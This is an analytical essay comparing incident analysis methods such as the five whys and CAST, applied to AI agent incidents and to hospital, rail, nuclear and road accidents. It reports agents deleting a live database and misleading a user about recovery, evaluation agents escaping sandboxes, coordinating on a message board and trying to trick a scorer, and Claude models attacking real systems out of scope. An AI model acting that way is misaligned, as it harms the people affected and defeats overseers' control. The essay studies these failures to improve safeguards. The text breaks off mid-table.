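Masad announced the main remedy on 20 July 2025, three days after the deletion. He wrote that Replit had spent the weekend starting to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post and also lists a one-click rollback supported by system-wide backups, and a planning or chat-only mode, in which a user can discuss a project without the agent changing it. The database separation was then still in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

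Every method in the table except the first five-whys chain leads to a recommendation for separate databases. The second chain reaches it in three answers, without a diagram. Its finding that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze also supports recommending the planning-only mode. If the harness enforces that mode, it works as a freeze even when the model disobeys instructions.

Better rollback is a slightly odd remedy, because the existing rollback had worked and it was the agent's statement about it that was wrong. A CAST investigator would want Lemkin to have a way to check that statement, and so would a five-whys investigator who added a branch for why he believed his data was gone. Replit now seems to provide one. Its documentation describes a list of daily backups, each with a restore button, so a customer can see what is recoverable without asking the agent.

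A careful five whys would therefore have produced all three items on Replit's list, and CAST does no better on them. Masad may not have needed a formal method, since he announced the separation while still promising a postmortem.

The case for CAST depends on the items missing from Replit's list. Separate databases would stop the agent from deleting live contacts, but the agent could still mislead a customer about them. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database while the published app uses the production one. But in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's forum, a user reproduces a conversation in which the agent apparently confused the two. The agent admits that replit.md explained the arrangement thoroughly and that it still gave "confidently wrong advice". Nobody has verified the post, and an agent's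 confession is poor evidence of why it erred. If the exchange is genuine, it also counts against one of the remedies in the table, because better documentation did not stop the agent from misinforming the user.

### Why instructions rank below changes of design

Safety engineers usually rank remedies by how much they depend on people acting correctly at the right moment. The hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking in workplace safety, puts removing a hazard first and rules and training near the bottom.

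The same reasons apply to AI agents. A stricter prompt would protect Lemkin's contacts only if the harness passed it to the model, the model recognised that the prompt covered the situation, and nothing later in the session outweighed it. At PocketOS, the second condition was doubtful because the rule the agent quoted covered only git commands. Separate databases would protect the contacts even if all three conditions failed.

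Retraining or replacing the model makes bad commands rarer, but whether they become rare enough depends on how often people use the agent. If a new model ran a destructive command in one session in 10,000, a platform with a million sessions a month would still have 100 such sessions. If the agent could write to live data, some of those customers would lose data.

This ranking is only a rule of thumb. Design changes remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones, so an agent that can't write to live records can't repair them either. A design safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing, as SaaStr discovered about its shared database. Adding a line to a prompt takes a minute, and Replit would have been sensible to do so while its engineers worked on the separation.

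### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's first repair

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment intended to keep them off the internet, and lacked some of the safeguards in the versions OpenAI gives customers. They escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

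OpenAI's August technical report on the breach shows that the company had tried to fix the problem a week before the breach. On 5 July its responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline, closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route.

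The responders had stopped at a cause they knew how to fix, which is the stopping rule that critics of the five whys object to. They had little time, and a longer investigation might have missed the second route too. But they also lacked information that other people at OpenAI already had. Agents that were supposed to work alone had been using the internal service as a message board since May, and one internal team had seen this late that month. On 27 June, on-call staff linked an alert to the same kind of activity and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the messages were when they dealt with the outage in July.

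An investigator who began a five-whys chain with how the agents got out would probably have missed this. In CAST's terms, there was feedback, as there was with the invented people in Lemkin's database, but no one with the authority to act on it did so.

### OpenAI's causes and the independent investigators' causes

Besides describing the escape route, OpenAI's report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. It also describes how training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the test environment. For security, it calls for controls that are independent of one another, as the arithmetic of the Swiss-cheese model requires.

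The remedies fall under containment, monitoring, alignment (training and testing models to behave as intended) and incident response. Some concern people's authority. For example, when the new monitoring system pages staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A CAST investigator might well have made that recommendation after reading about the events of 27 June. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company built the system and is making this claim in hindsight.

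Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training or the planned remedies, so they recommend no remedies, though their findings have implications for what OpenAI should change.

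Both reports treat impossible tasks as a cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days, so agents that found one another could organise large projects.

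The reports differ about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's account, they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents already had a way of producing the right answer. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not reaching the answer in the intended way.

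The best remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by storing solutions more securely. That would do little for agents that already had answers and wanted to make them look legitimate. For those agents, it would help more to remove the impossible tasks or let them report that a task is impossible without penalty.

OpenAI's plan of action doesn't seem to include either. OpenAI names impossible tasks as a significant factor, but none of the changes it lists is a check that evaluation tasks can be solved. Anthropic has since asked the outside organisations that test its models to make that check before each evaluation. Perhaps OpenAI does it routinely, or thinks that a model should behave well even when its task is hopeless, which would be a reasonable standard. Still, a reader could easily find the gap by comparing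 the list of causes with the list of remedies.

The independent investigation also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises and could not run the main model involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse the records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. These limits make their conclusions about the agents' motives less certain than their message counts.

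METR has asked for deeper investigations than this one. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. No independent researchers appear to have done this yet for the Hugging Face breach.

### How much an instruction could have done

The Hugging Face breach also provides evidence for and against the ranking of remedies. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompts already clearly told each agent to use only one intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked extremely hard to get around it. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

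OpenAI later built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the harness and standing instructions that customers get could cut that rate by more than 99 per cent, which suggests that a remedy ranked near the bottom can still have a very large effect.

I don't think the result overturns the ranking. The experiments changed the harness and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, and seven persistent agents could still do harm. But there might have been no attackers at all, because the attack grew as agents recruited one another and might never have started with so few. The result is a good reason to include standing instructions in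 every evaluation, but it doesn't justify leaving a route to the internet open.

### "Misconfiguration" as a stopping point

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The test environment was supplied by Irregular, a company that builds such environments for AI developers. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration and judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

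Calling the cause "misconfiguration" explains as little as saying "the model ignored its instructions", because it only restates that the environment was open when it should have been sealed. Useful follow-up questions include why neither company checked the setting and why one wrong setting was enough to cause the incident.

Anthropic's July post says that either company could have tested the internet connections beforehand, monitored the runs as they happened or reviewed the records more thoroughly. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and use monitoring that can end a run.

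One of the new rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is a false claim about the environment and misleads the model about its situation. This small change came from asking what the model had been led to assume, which is what an analyst using CAST asks about a process model.

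Calling the cause "misconfiguration" stopped the engineering investigation only briefly, if at all, but it did cut short the inquiry into what was wrong with the model. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew its earlier conclusion that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. That conclusion was based mainly on Claude saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic now thinks it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

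Anthropic got its new evidence by replaying the incidents with changed information, and Replit could run the same test. Giving Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

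The two results call for different remedies. A clearer statement of scope would probably help with a model like Opus 4.7 but might not help with Mythos 5, in which case Anthropic would have to change the training or rely on limits outside the model. Calling the cause a "misconfiguration" hides this difference because it explains the behavior of every model in the open environment the same way.

Anthropic also tested how much a newer model would help. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour. If the figures are roughly right, using a newer model would have helped but not been enough, whereas Anthropic believes that sealing the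 environments would have prevented all four incidents.

In these cases, Anthropic first stopped at an operational fault, the reverse of the worry that investigators will stop at "the model erred". That finding was more convenient for Anthropic because it makes the model. Anthropic may simply have been hasty, since it says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it corrected itself publicly within about six weeks. But a first explanation can keep circulating after it is corrected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on the September assessment but still says that the environment accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it".

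A separate incident shows that this kind of behaviour does not require a misconfiguration. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What repetition across companies shows

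The Record reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during testing by Irregular, and that each blamed some form of misconfiguration. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a further report that the model altered that company's internal environment.

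The three companies shared a supplier, Irregular, and one weakness in how it set up its tests could account for all the cases. The repetition is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the companies' models have the same fault or that the whole industry is careless.

The repetition shows the drawback of investigating one company at a time. Each developer could truthfully report that its evaluator had misconfigured a test and consider the matter closed once Irregular had changed the setting. None would learn from its own records that its competitors had the same problem. Because CAST has a looser stopping rule, an investigator using it would be more likely to include the supplier and its other customers. But no developer could interview its competitors' staff, so such an investigation would probably require a regulator or an industry body.

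Parts of Irregular's explanation stop at the immediate cause. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company attributed the incidents partly to unintentionally giving the models internet access. "Human oversight" here means a mistake, which leaves open why nobody caught it for months. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during evaluations, an industry-wide remedy.

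The two companies may disagree about what that standard should be. Irregular says models need internet access for a full test of their cyber abilities, while Anthropic wants evaluations to run without it by default, with exceptions where testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. They have to agree on the safety constraint before anyone can say whether a particular connection is a misconfiguration.

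Anthropic also failed to detect the incidents promptly. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident went unnoticed for even longer, since it dates from January and Anthropic found it in August. Correcting the setting alone would not have improved detection.

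### A short list that gets done

Replit's list had three items, and work on the most important one started within days. OpenAI's plan has 34 numbered items under its four headings, and several describe tools that the company is still developing. A CAST investigation will tend to produce a long list like OpenAI's. A critic could reasonably say that the longer list is worse, because minor items take up limited engineering time that could go to the one that would have prevented the loss.

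Readers also have to choose among so many items. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on incident response in its headline, although OpenAI gives alignment and containment at least as much space. A manager who wants to fund only one part of the plan could be just as selective and cite the report in support.

Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 its systems were finding faulty training environments faster than people could filter or fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. These were warnings rather than recommendations, but a company with 34 remedies to carry out could also run short of attention. In April Anthropic froze all changes to those environments for about a month while it rebuilt its checks, but a start-up with paying customers may not be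 able to do that.

But OpenAI's responders also completed a short list of fixes over 5 and 6 July. Agents were back on the internet two days later. A short list is better only if it has the right fixes, and a hurried team is likely to keep the easy ones, such as a patch or a new line in a prompt.

A long analysis doesn't have to create a long list of work for the first week, though. Investigators could find as many causes as the incident warrants, then start with the remedies that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Every other remedy would need either a named owner and a date or an open decision to reject it, so that the next investigator can see what the company knew. For Replit, separate databases would come first and an enforced freeze second. The second five-whys chain supports those same two remedies, so a team with only an afternoon to investigate would lose fairly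 little by starting there.

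## Studies that compared the methods on the same accident

Applying the methods in turn to the Replit deletion can't show which is best, because an analyst who has already listed the missing defences knows what to put in a control structure. A fairer test would give the same accident to separate teams, each using a different method, and check their findings against what really happened. Researchers in medicine, rail, nuclear power and road safety have each done part of this. They often use "STAMP" to mean an analysis that follows the steps of CAST.

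### A tenfold insulin overdose

A patient in a British hospital had high blood sugar, and a diabetes specialist nurse recommended 10 units a day of insulin glargine U100. A doctor misread the recommendation and prescribed 100 units. Nurses gave that dose twice on one ward and once more after the patient moved to another provider's ward, where an advanced nurse practitioner spotted the mistake.

*Integrating Systemic Accident Analysis into Patient Safety Incident Investigation Practices*, by Canham, Jun and colleagues, compared two investigations of this overdose. A team of ten healthcare staff had already carried out a root-cause analysis. The team interviewed the people involved, read the records, and drew a timeline and a fishbone diagram. They named the doctor's misreading as the root cause and classed it as human error.

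Two human factors researchers from Loughborough University then drew a control structure from the team's finished report and took it to two workshops. Eighteen people from local health organisations attended the first, none of whom had worked on the root-cause analysis. Four people attended the second, including three from the original team. The two investigations led to these recommendations:

| Type of change | Root-cause analysis | STAMP analysis |
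|---|---|---|
| Individual behaviour | Personal reflection; insulin e-learning for all medical and nursing staff | Clear duties for doctors, nurses and pharmacists to check and query |
| Tools | A new diabetes assessment form | The same new form; the specialist nurse's advice in the electronic record; feedback to the manufacturer about the drug's name |
| Tasks and organisation | An insulin safety strategy | Specialist nurses who prescribe insulin themselves; a follow-up check on the patient; regular reminders to query odd doses; somebody to take queries to; fuller patient information |
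| Change management | None | A better process for designing and testing forms; faster review of old documents; a study of users' needs before new software |

The STAMP analysis produced 12 recommendations. The root-cause analysis produced four, and two of those (the form and the strategy) were already under way before the overdose. The best of the 12 is probably to let specialist nurses prescribe, because that removes the step where a doctor could misread a note. Some of the others are hardly stronger than e-learning, such as regular reminders to nurses, which belong near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

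The original team's fishbone diagram included systemic factors, such as the unclear advice on the form, the paper prescription, the different strengths in which glargine is sold, and the doctor working away from the usual ward. Yet the only new steps the team recommended were reflection and training, which left those factors unaddressed. Canham and colleagues think the diagram was partly responsible, because it lists factors without showing how they affect one another. They also cite research in which investigators recommended what their organisation knew how to fix, had control over and could afford. If that was the main reason, a different diagram would not have changed the recommendations much.

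The stages of the STAMP analysis took the researchers a total of 26 hours, on top of the original investigation. Most stages involved two or three researchers, so the total was 47 person-hours if all of them worked throughout each stage. The participants contributed another 62 person-hours (18 people for three hours and four people for two). These figures cover only the time needed to add STAMP to a finished investigation. Nobody recorded how long the root-cause analysis took, so the two methods can't be compared on time.

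The design favoured STAMP. The researchers started from the hospital team's report, so they had the results of its interviews without doing any themselves. They also brought in new people, who might have had new ideas with any method. Canham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of STAMP from that of having experts run the workshops. A useful control would have been a second fishbone diagram, drawn by a similar group with equally skilled help and the same number of hours. That group would probably have thought of more recommendations too.

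The study also covers only one incident, and the researchers could not find out what the hospital did with the recommendations. It is good evidence that a STAMP workshop can widen a list of remedies, but it does not show whether the wider list made patients safer.

### The Grayrigg derailment

In February 2007 an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, and one passenger died. The bars that kept the movable rails in position had failed one after another. A local manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier but forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed that he had done it.

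Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with three methods: the version of Reason's model that Australia's transport safety bureau uses, AcciMap, and CAST without its final step of making recommendations. In AcciMap, devised by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, an analyst places events, decisions and conditions on levels from equipment up to government and joins them with arrows in a single diagram. Underwood did the Australian and CAST analyses, Waterson did the AcciMap, and they then reviewed each other's work.

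All three analyses pointed to how Network Rail, which manages Britain's railway infrastructure, handled maintenance. With CAST, the analyst had to write down what each part of the organisation was responsible for and what feedback it received, which the other two methods left partly implicit. But CAST took roughly twice as long as either, and its results were spread over several documents and would be harder to explain to somebody outside the field. Underwood and Waterson conclude that the Australian model suits working investigators, who are under pressure to finish, and that CAST may suit researchers better.

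This study fairly compares how convenient CAST and the Australian model are to use, because one person applied both to the same material. It is much weaker evidence of which method leads to more discoveries, because in all three analyses the two researchers were rearranging facts from the official accident report. They also produced no recommendations to compare.

The official report also lacked information about the top of the system. It had nothing about national government for the AcciMap, and too little about Network Rail's history for the CAST analyst to tell whether its reorganisations had made an accident more likely. These gaps remained after a full investigation by an independent government branch. Outsiders analysing the Replit deletion have far less information, so their analyses will probably have larger gaps.

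### Two nuclear events, analysed again

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial of CAST came closer to testing whether the method leads investigators to causes that others missed. The commission invited more than 60 staff to a series of sessions. According to Thomas and colleagues, participants first practised on a fictional incident and then worked on two real ones in groups of two to five. A CAST expert answered their questions and reviewed their results after every step.

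At the end, the groups compared their results with the official investigations and corrective actions. Most of the causes they found with CAST did not appear in the official results. These additional causes included mistaken engineering assumptions, gaps in the methods that should have exposed those assumptions, and faults in management. Groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

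Thomas and colleagues don't say how many people took part in the comparison or how long the groups spent on it. No group analysed the same events with another method. The paper also doesn't report that anybody checked the additional causes against plant records or interviews, so an additional cause might be something the official investigators missed, something they considered and rejected, or a plausible guess. One participant wrote that the hard part was getting the information needed to fill the gaps in what happened and why.

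At the end of a course on CAST, all the participants answered yes to a yes-or-no question about whether the commission would benefit from it. One also asked for a "blank slate" example of how CAST compares with current methods, an experiment the trial did not include.

### Eight methods and one automated car

In March 2018, an automated Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software classified her on the third attempt and determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the car did not brake because Uber's engineers had disabled emergency braking to avoid an erratic ride. The police allege that the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, which she disputes.

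In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied eight methods to this collision. The RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation, had commissioned the work to choose a method for a trial of road collision investigation. Three human factors experts, including Stanton, rated the methods on how many levels of the system they covered, how well they fitted a theory of accidents, and how sound and how practical they were. Some ratings for four of the methods are below. In fault tree analysis, an investigator works back from the accident through the combinations of events that led to it. HFACS is the classification scheme built on Reason's model.

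| Criterion | AcciMap | Fault tree analysis | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every level from equipment to government | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ease of use | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Time to apply | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Simplicity of interpretation | High | High | High | Medium |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | High | Medium | None rated |

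The experts preferred AcciMap. It ranked first on theory and practicality, tied for first with CAST on coverage of levels, and tied for first with fault tree analysis on soundness. Stanton had helped devise one of the other methods but did not choose it.

The theoretical criteria were not neutral, though. Stanton took the seven principles from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and says it is perhaps no surprise that AcciMap did well on them. AcciMap covered every principle except the gradual drift of a system from safe to unsafe, which investigators using CAST ask about in its fourth step.

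The CAST analysis was also thin, with only one diagram and a page of text. It left out the detailed analysis of key people that Stanton describes as part of the method. For instance, it did not explain what Uber's engineers believed about the software when they disabled the brakes. The comparison therefore rated CAST poorly for the time it takes without including the time-consuming analysis that is supposed to justify it.

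The eight analyses are more informative than the ratings. All of them include the disabled emergency braking, even the simplest, which is little more than a timeline. The methods gave similarly consistent results about separate databases for Replit. The analyses differ mainly in how far they extend beyond the car to the company and government. The AcciMap includes the governor of Arizona, who encouraged Uber to test there after California had revoked its vehicle registrations, while the fault tree goes no further than the design of the drivers' eight-hour shifts. However, the agreement about the brakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because one author prepared all eight analyses from the same public information.

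### Would another investigator find the same causes?

An accident analysis method is reliable if different analysts who use it on the same accident get the same results, or if one analyst gets the same results twice. It is valid if the results are correct. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, if investigators concluded "the model erred" after every AI agent incident, they would always agree but would often be wrong.

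Underwood and Waterson rated reliability as moderate for CAST and the Australian model, and low for AcciMap. The experts in Stanton's study rated AcciMap's reliability as medium and did not rate CAST. Both sets of ratings are opinions, and Underwood and Waterson say so.

The sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol in April 2014 allowed a more direct check because several groups of researchers analysed it separately. The disaster killed 304 people, most of them young (Lee, Moh and colleagues, 2017, *Applying the AcciMap methodology to investigate the tragic Sewol Ferry accident*). *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two of the studies that used AcciMap with two that used STAMP.

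They measured reliability as the overlap between the causes identified in two studies that used the same method. The overlap was 65 per cent for STAMP and 38 per cent for AcciMap. They suggest STAMP did better because it is more structured. This seems likely, since two analysts answering the same questions about each controller will tend to write similar things. They also found that the STAMP studies made a wider range of recommendations, spread over more levels of the system.

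These percentages come from one pair of studies for each method, so a third STAMP study could change the comparison considerably. The percentage of overlap also depends on how it is calculated. If two analysts each list 20 causes and have 13 in common, they share 65 per cent of either list but only 48 per cent of the 27 different causes they found between them. The result also depends on whether the person comparing the lists treats "poor training" and "no emergency drills" as one cause or two.

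To assess validity, Filho and colleagues measured the overlap between studies that used different methods and found it was as low as 8 per cent. Part of the gap may be a difference in vocabulary, so this figure may overstate how much an investigator's findings depend on the method. An AcciMap contains events and decisions, while a STAMP analysis contains flaws in control and feedback. An analyst using the Swiss-cheese model would write that Replit had no separation between development and production, and one using CAST would write that nothing enforced the limit on changes to live records. A strict reader might count these as two causes, although one change to the product fixes both.

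Agreement between methods is also a questionable measure of validity. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and if one of them is right, we can't tell which from low agreement alone.

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested the "criterion-referenced" validity of AcciMap, CAST and the newer AcciNet by comparing analysts' results with a reference standard. They called for further research to show that such methods, including CAST, work as expected before investigators use them with confidence. Leveson had published the theory behind CAST about 17 years earlier.

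*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024), a companion study of the same three methods, examined whether analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier work. It found no meaningful difference between the methods in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. CAST's greater structure therefore does not seem to have improved that consistency much, though it may still help different analysts agree.

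A small group of researchers produced these studies. Waterson co-wrote the insulin, Grayrigg and Sewol studies and the validity study by Hulme and colleagues. Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, who rated methods alongside Stanton, also co-wrote the validity study. This overlap is not improper, since few people work on the subject, but the studies agree partly because the same people designed them. A study by new researchers with no favourite method would be a better check than another paper from this group.

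### More findings and truer findings

The insulin study and the nuclear trial both favour CAST mainly because its users reported more findings. This is unsurprising because an investigator using CAST has to write something about every controller. The number of findings therefore grows with the size of the diagram, whether or not each controller contributed to the accident.

Some of the resulting entries are weak. Stanton's CAST analysis of the Uber collision lists as a control flaw that the police did not detect and arrest the pedestrian, who had taken drugs. An arrest would have kept her off that road, but the entry is almost no help in working out how to test automated cars. In the insulin study, the entry for the hospital pharmacy's mental model is that the prescription was appropriate. The same entry could describe anyone who lets a prescription through, including a pharmacist who had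 never looked at the dose. It repeats the event in different words, a fault Allspaw also found in chains of whys.

The 2024 reliability study used signal detection theory to score the analyses. The theory was developed for problems such as deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. Applying it to accidents requires a reference list of causes. A cause on both the analyst's list and the reference list is a hit, one only on the reference list is a miss, and one only on the analyst's list is a false alarm.

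Suppose, purely for illustration, that an accident has 20 causes on the reference list.

| | Short analysis | Long analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Causes reported | 8 | 30 |
| Hits | 7 | 14 |
| Misses | 13 | 6 |
| False alarms | 1 | 16 |
| Share of the reference list found | 35% | 70% |
| Share of reported causes that are right | 88% | 47% |

The long analysis produces nearly four times as many findings but only twice as many real causes, and more than half of its findings are wrong. For the nuclear trial, we have only the number of findings, the equivalent of the first row.

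Which analysis is better depends on how its findings are used. If investigators treat the 30 causes as questions and check them, ruling out the false alarms takes some time, but the seven additional correct causes may be worth it. If a company turns all 30 into tasks for its engineers, it will spend more than half its effort on things that had no part in the accident. CAST's users also write down questions as they work, which is an advantage that a count of causes doesn't capture, though it only helps if somebody answers them.

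The main weakness of this approach is the reference list. Only experts can write one for a ferry accident or a derailment, and those trained in systems methods will include regulators and budgets. An investigator who used a shorter method would then score badly for leaving these out, even if changing them would have made no difference. None of the studies measured whether adopting one method's recommendations was followed by fewer accidents than adopting another's, which would be the best evidence.

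None of these studies tested the five whys either. Root-cause analysis was the simplest method that the insulin study compared with STAMP, and a ten-member hospital team carried it out using a fishbone diagram. The studies therefore neither support nor refute the suggestion that a good chain of three whys would have given Replit most of what it needed.

### What carries over to AI agents

The Uber collision is the most similar of these accidents to an AI agent incident, but the similarity is limited. The car's software did not choose among tools or write reports about its work, so investigators never had to decide how much to trust such reports.

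The insulin overdose may be a better guide to AI agent incidents, although no computer caused it. Someone misread a written instruction, nothing stopped the absurd command, and everyone who handled it afterwards accepted it. The nurses noticed that the dose was large, but they had seen large doses before and asked only each other. Replit's harness passed on the agent's deletion command much as the nurses passed on the prescription. E-learning for hospital staff is similar to a stricter prompt for an agent. Letting the specialist nurse prescribe is closer to removing the agent's write access, because both changes remove the step at which a misreading does harm.

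If the comparison holds, a software team that runs a root-cause analysis should worry more about how it chooses the fixes than about its diagram. The hospital team listed the unclear form on its fishbone diagram but still recommended personal reflection. A team at an AI company could just as easily list a shared database as a cause and then respond by adding a line to the prompt.

CAST probably takes longer for AI agent incidents too, and investigators probably still need an experienced guide. The exact ratios may not carry over, because Underwood and Waterson worked from a finished report. A company investigating its own agent has to collect logs first, which might take most of the time whichever method it uses.

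The workshops are harder to reproduce. In the insulin study, the researchers knew little about prescribing and relied on nurses, pharmacists and safety managers to correct the control structure. Replit's engineers could do the same for the harness and the database, but nobody could do it for the language model, because it has no experienced colleagues who know from doing the same job why an empty query might lead to a deletion.

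Investigators of AI agents can replay a session, as Anthropic did, whereas rail and hospital researchers can't run an accident again. Replays would provide a list of causes to check each method's findings against, without relying on expert opinion, at least for causes close to the agent. Several teams could work independently from the same logs for the same number of hours, each using a different method. Someone else would then remove each proposed cause in turn and replay the session to see whether deletions became rarer. For example, if a team blamed the wording of the freeze, replays with better wording could test whether it helped.

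Such a test would be biased against CAST, because the additional findings its users make are mostly about management, and nobody can replay a management decision such as Replit's to release its agent. Evidence for those findings would have to come from many incidents. A platform with many customers can collect it more easily than a hospital with one overdose, because the platform can count how often its agents try to change live data before and after it changes its release rules.

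## Whether CAST costs too much for small incidents

Engineers who count how often their platform's agents try to change live data will find many attempts that did no lasting harm. They can't hold a workshop on every one, and the typical loss may be a test file that somebody restored in a minute. So an engineer could believe that CAST finds more of the real causes than Five Whys does and still refuse to use it.

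The objection to using CAST for small incidents has five parts. CAST takes too many hours, and people need training before they can use it. It calls for interviews and records that the investigator may not be able to get. Its results are hard to present, and many of its findings are things that nobody at the review can change.

### What investigators complain about

The main evidence for the objection comes from *Systemic accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013), which reports interviews with 42 safety experts from ten countries, including nine full-time accident investigators. The questions were about systemic methods in general, including AcciMap and STAMP, so only some of the complaints concern CAST. Most of the practitioners didn't know the leading systemic methods, so few were complaining from experience.

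About a quarter of the 42 participants brought up how long an analysis takes, including 44 per cent of the full-time investigators and 6 per cent of the health and safety professionals. One investigator said that, for lack of funding, there was a 14 in 15 chance that the team would not attend an accident it should investigate. One health and safety professional started with the five whys on simple incidents and kept a more elaborate method for major ones.

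Almost as many people mentioned training. One remembered a week-long course that had shrunk to a day and a half, while another said their employer put new investigators through a two-year diploma. Engineers who review incidents alongside other work would probably not get even a day and a half.

One researcher expected to go back to simpler methods in industry because "the data wouldn't be there" for a systemic method. Underwood and Waterson add that a supplier may hold sensitive documents, and that an investigator may be too junior to interview senior managers. A Replit engineer would face both problems when trying to find out how Anthropic had trained Claude, or why Replit's own management had approved a release.

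The sharpest complaint about presentation came from a human factors expert, who said that anyone who used an AcciMap to argue that a system was safe would "get laughed out of the room" because the method is so subjective.

As for findings that nobody can act on, an accident investigator noted that managers who run their own inquiries are unlikely to examine their own chain of command. *Root Cause Analysis? You're Doing It Wrong*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts by a software engineer who favours CAST, warns that managers will ask why anyone is wasting time on problems the company can't fix. They might ask this about the post's own example, in which a two-hour outage cost a customer a little over $2,000 in working time and the sample analysis lists 19 things that a well-run software team should have in place.

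Underwood and Waterson interviewed whoever was available, so their interviews show that the complaints exist but not how common they are. One of the 42 interviewees also thought that STAMP made "absolute sense" for highly automated systems that depend on reliable software, a description that fits Replit better than it fits most of the workplaces in the study.

### Six trainees and a two-hour workshop

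In *Accident investigation in the wild*, Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite (2016) tested CAST with six trainee aviation investigators. The trainees had examined the site, interviewed witnesses and collected documents in a simulated inquiry into a train that hit two track workers and killed one. They then had a two-hour workshop, including a briefing, to analyse their evidence with CAST.

Afterwards they rated the method from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The averages below come from Underwood's fuller account, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap* (2013).

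| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
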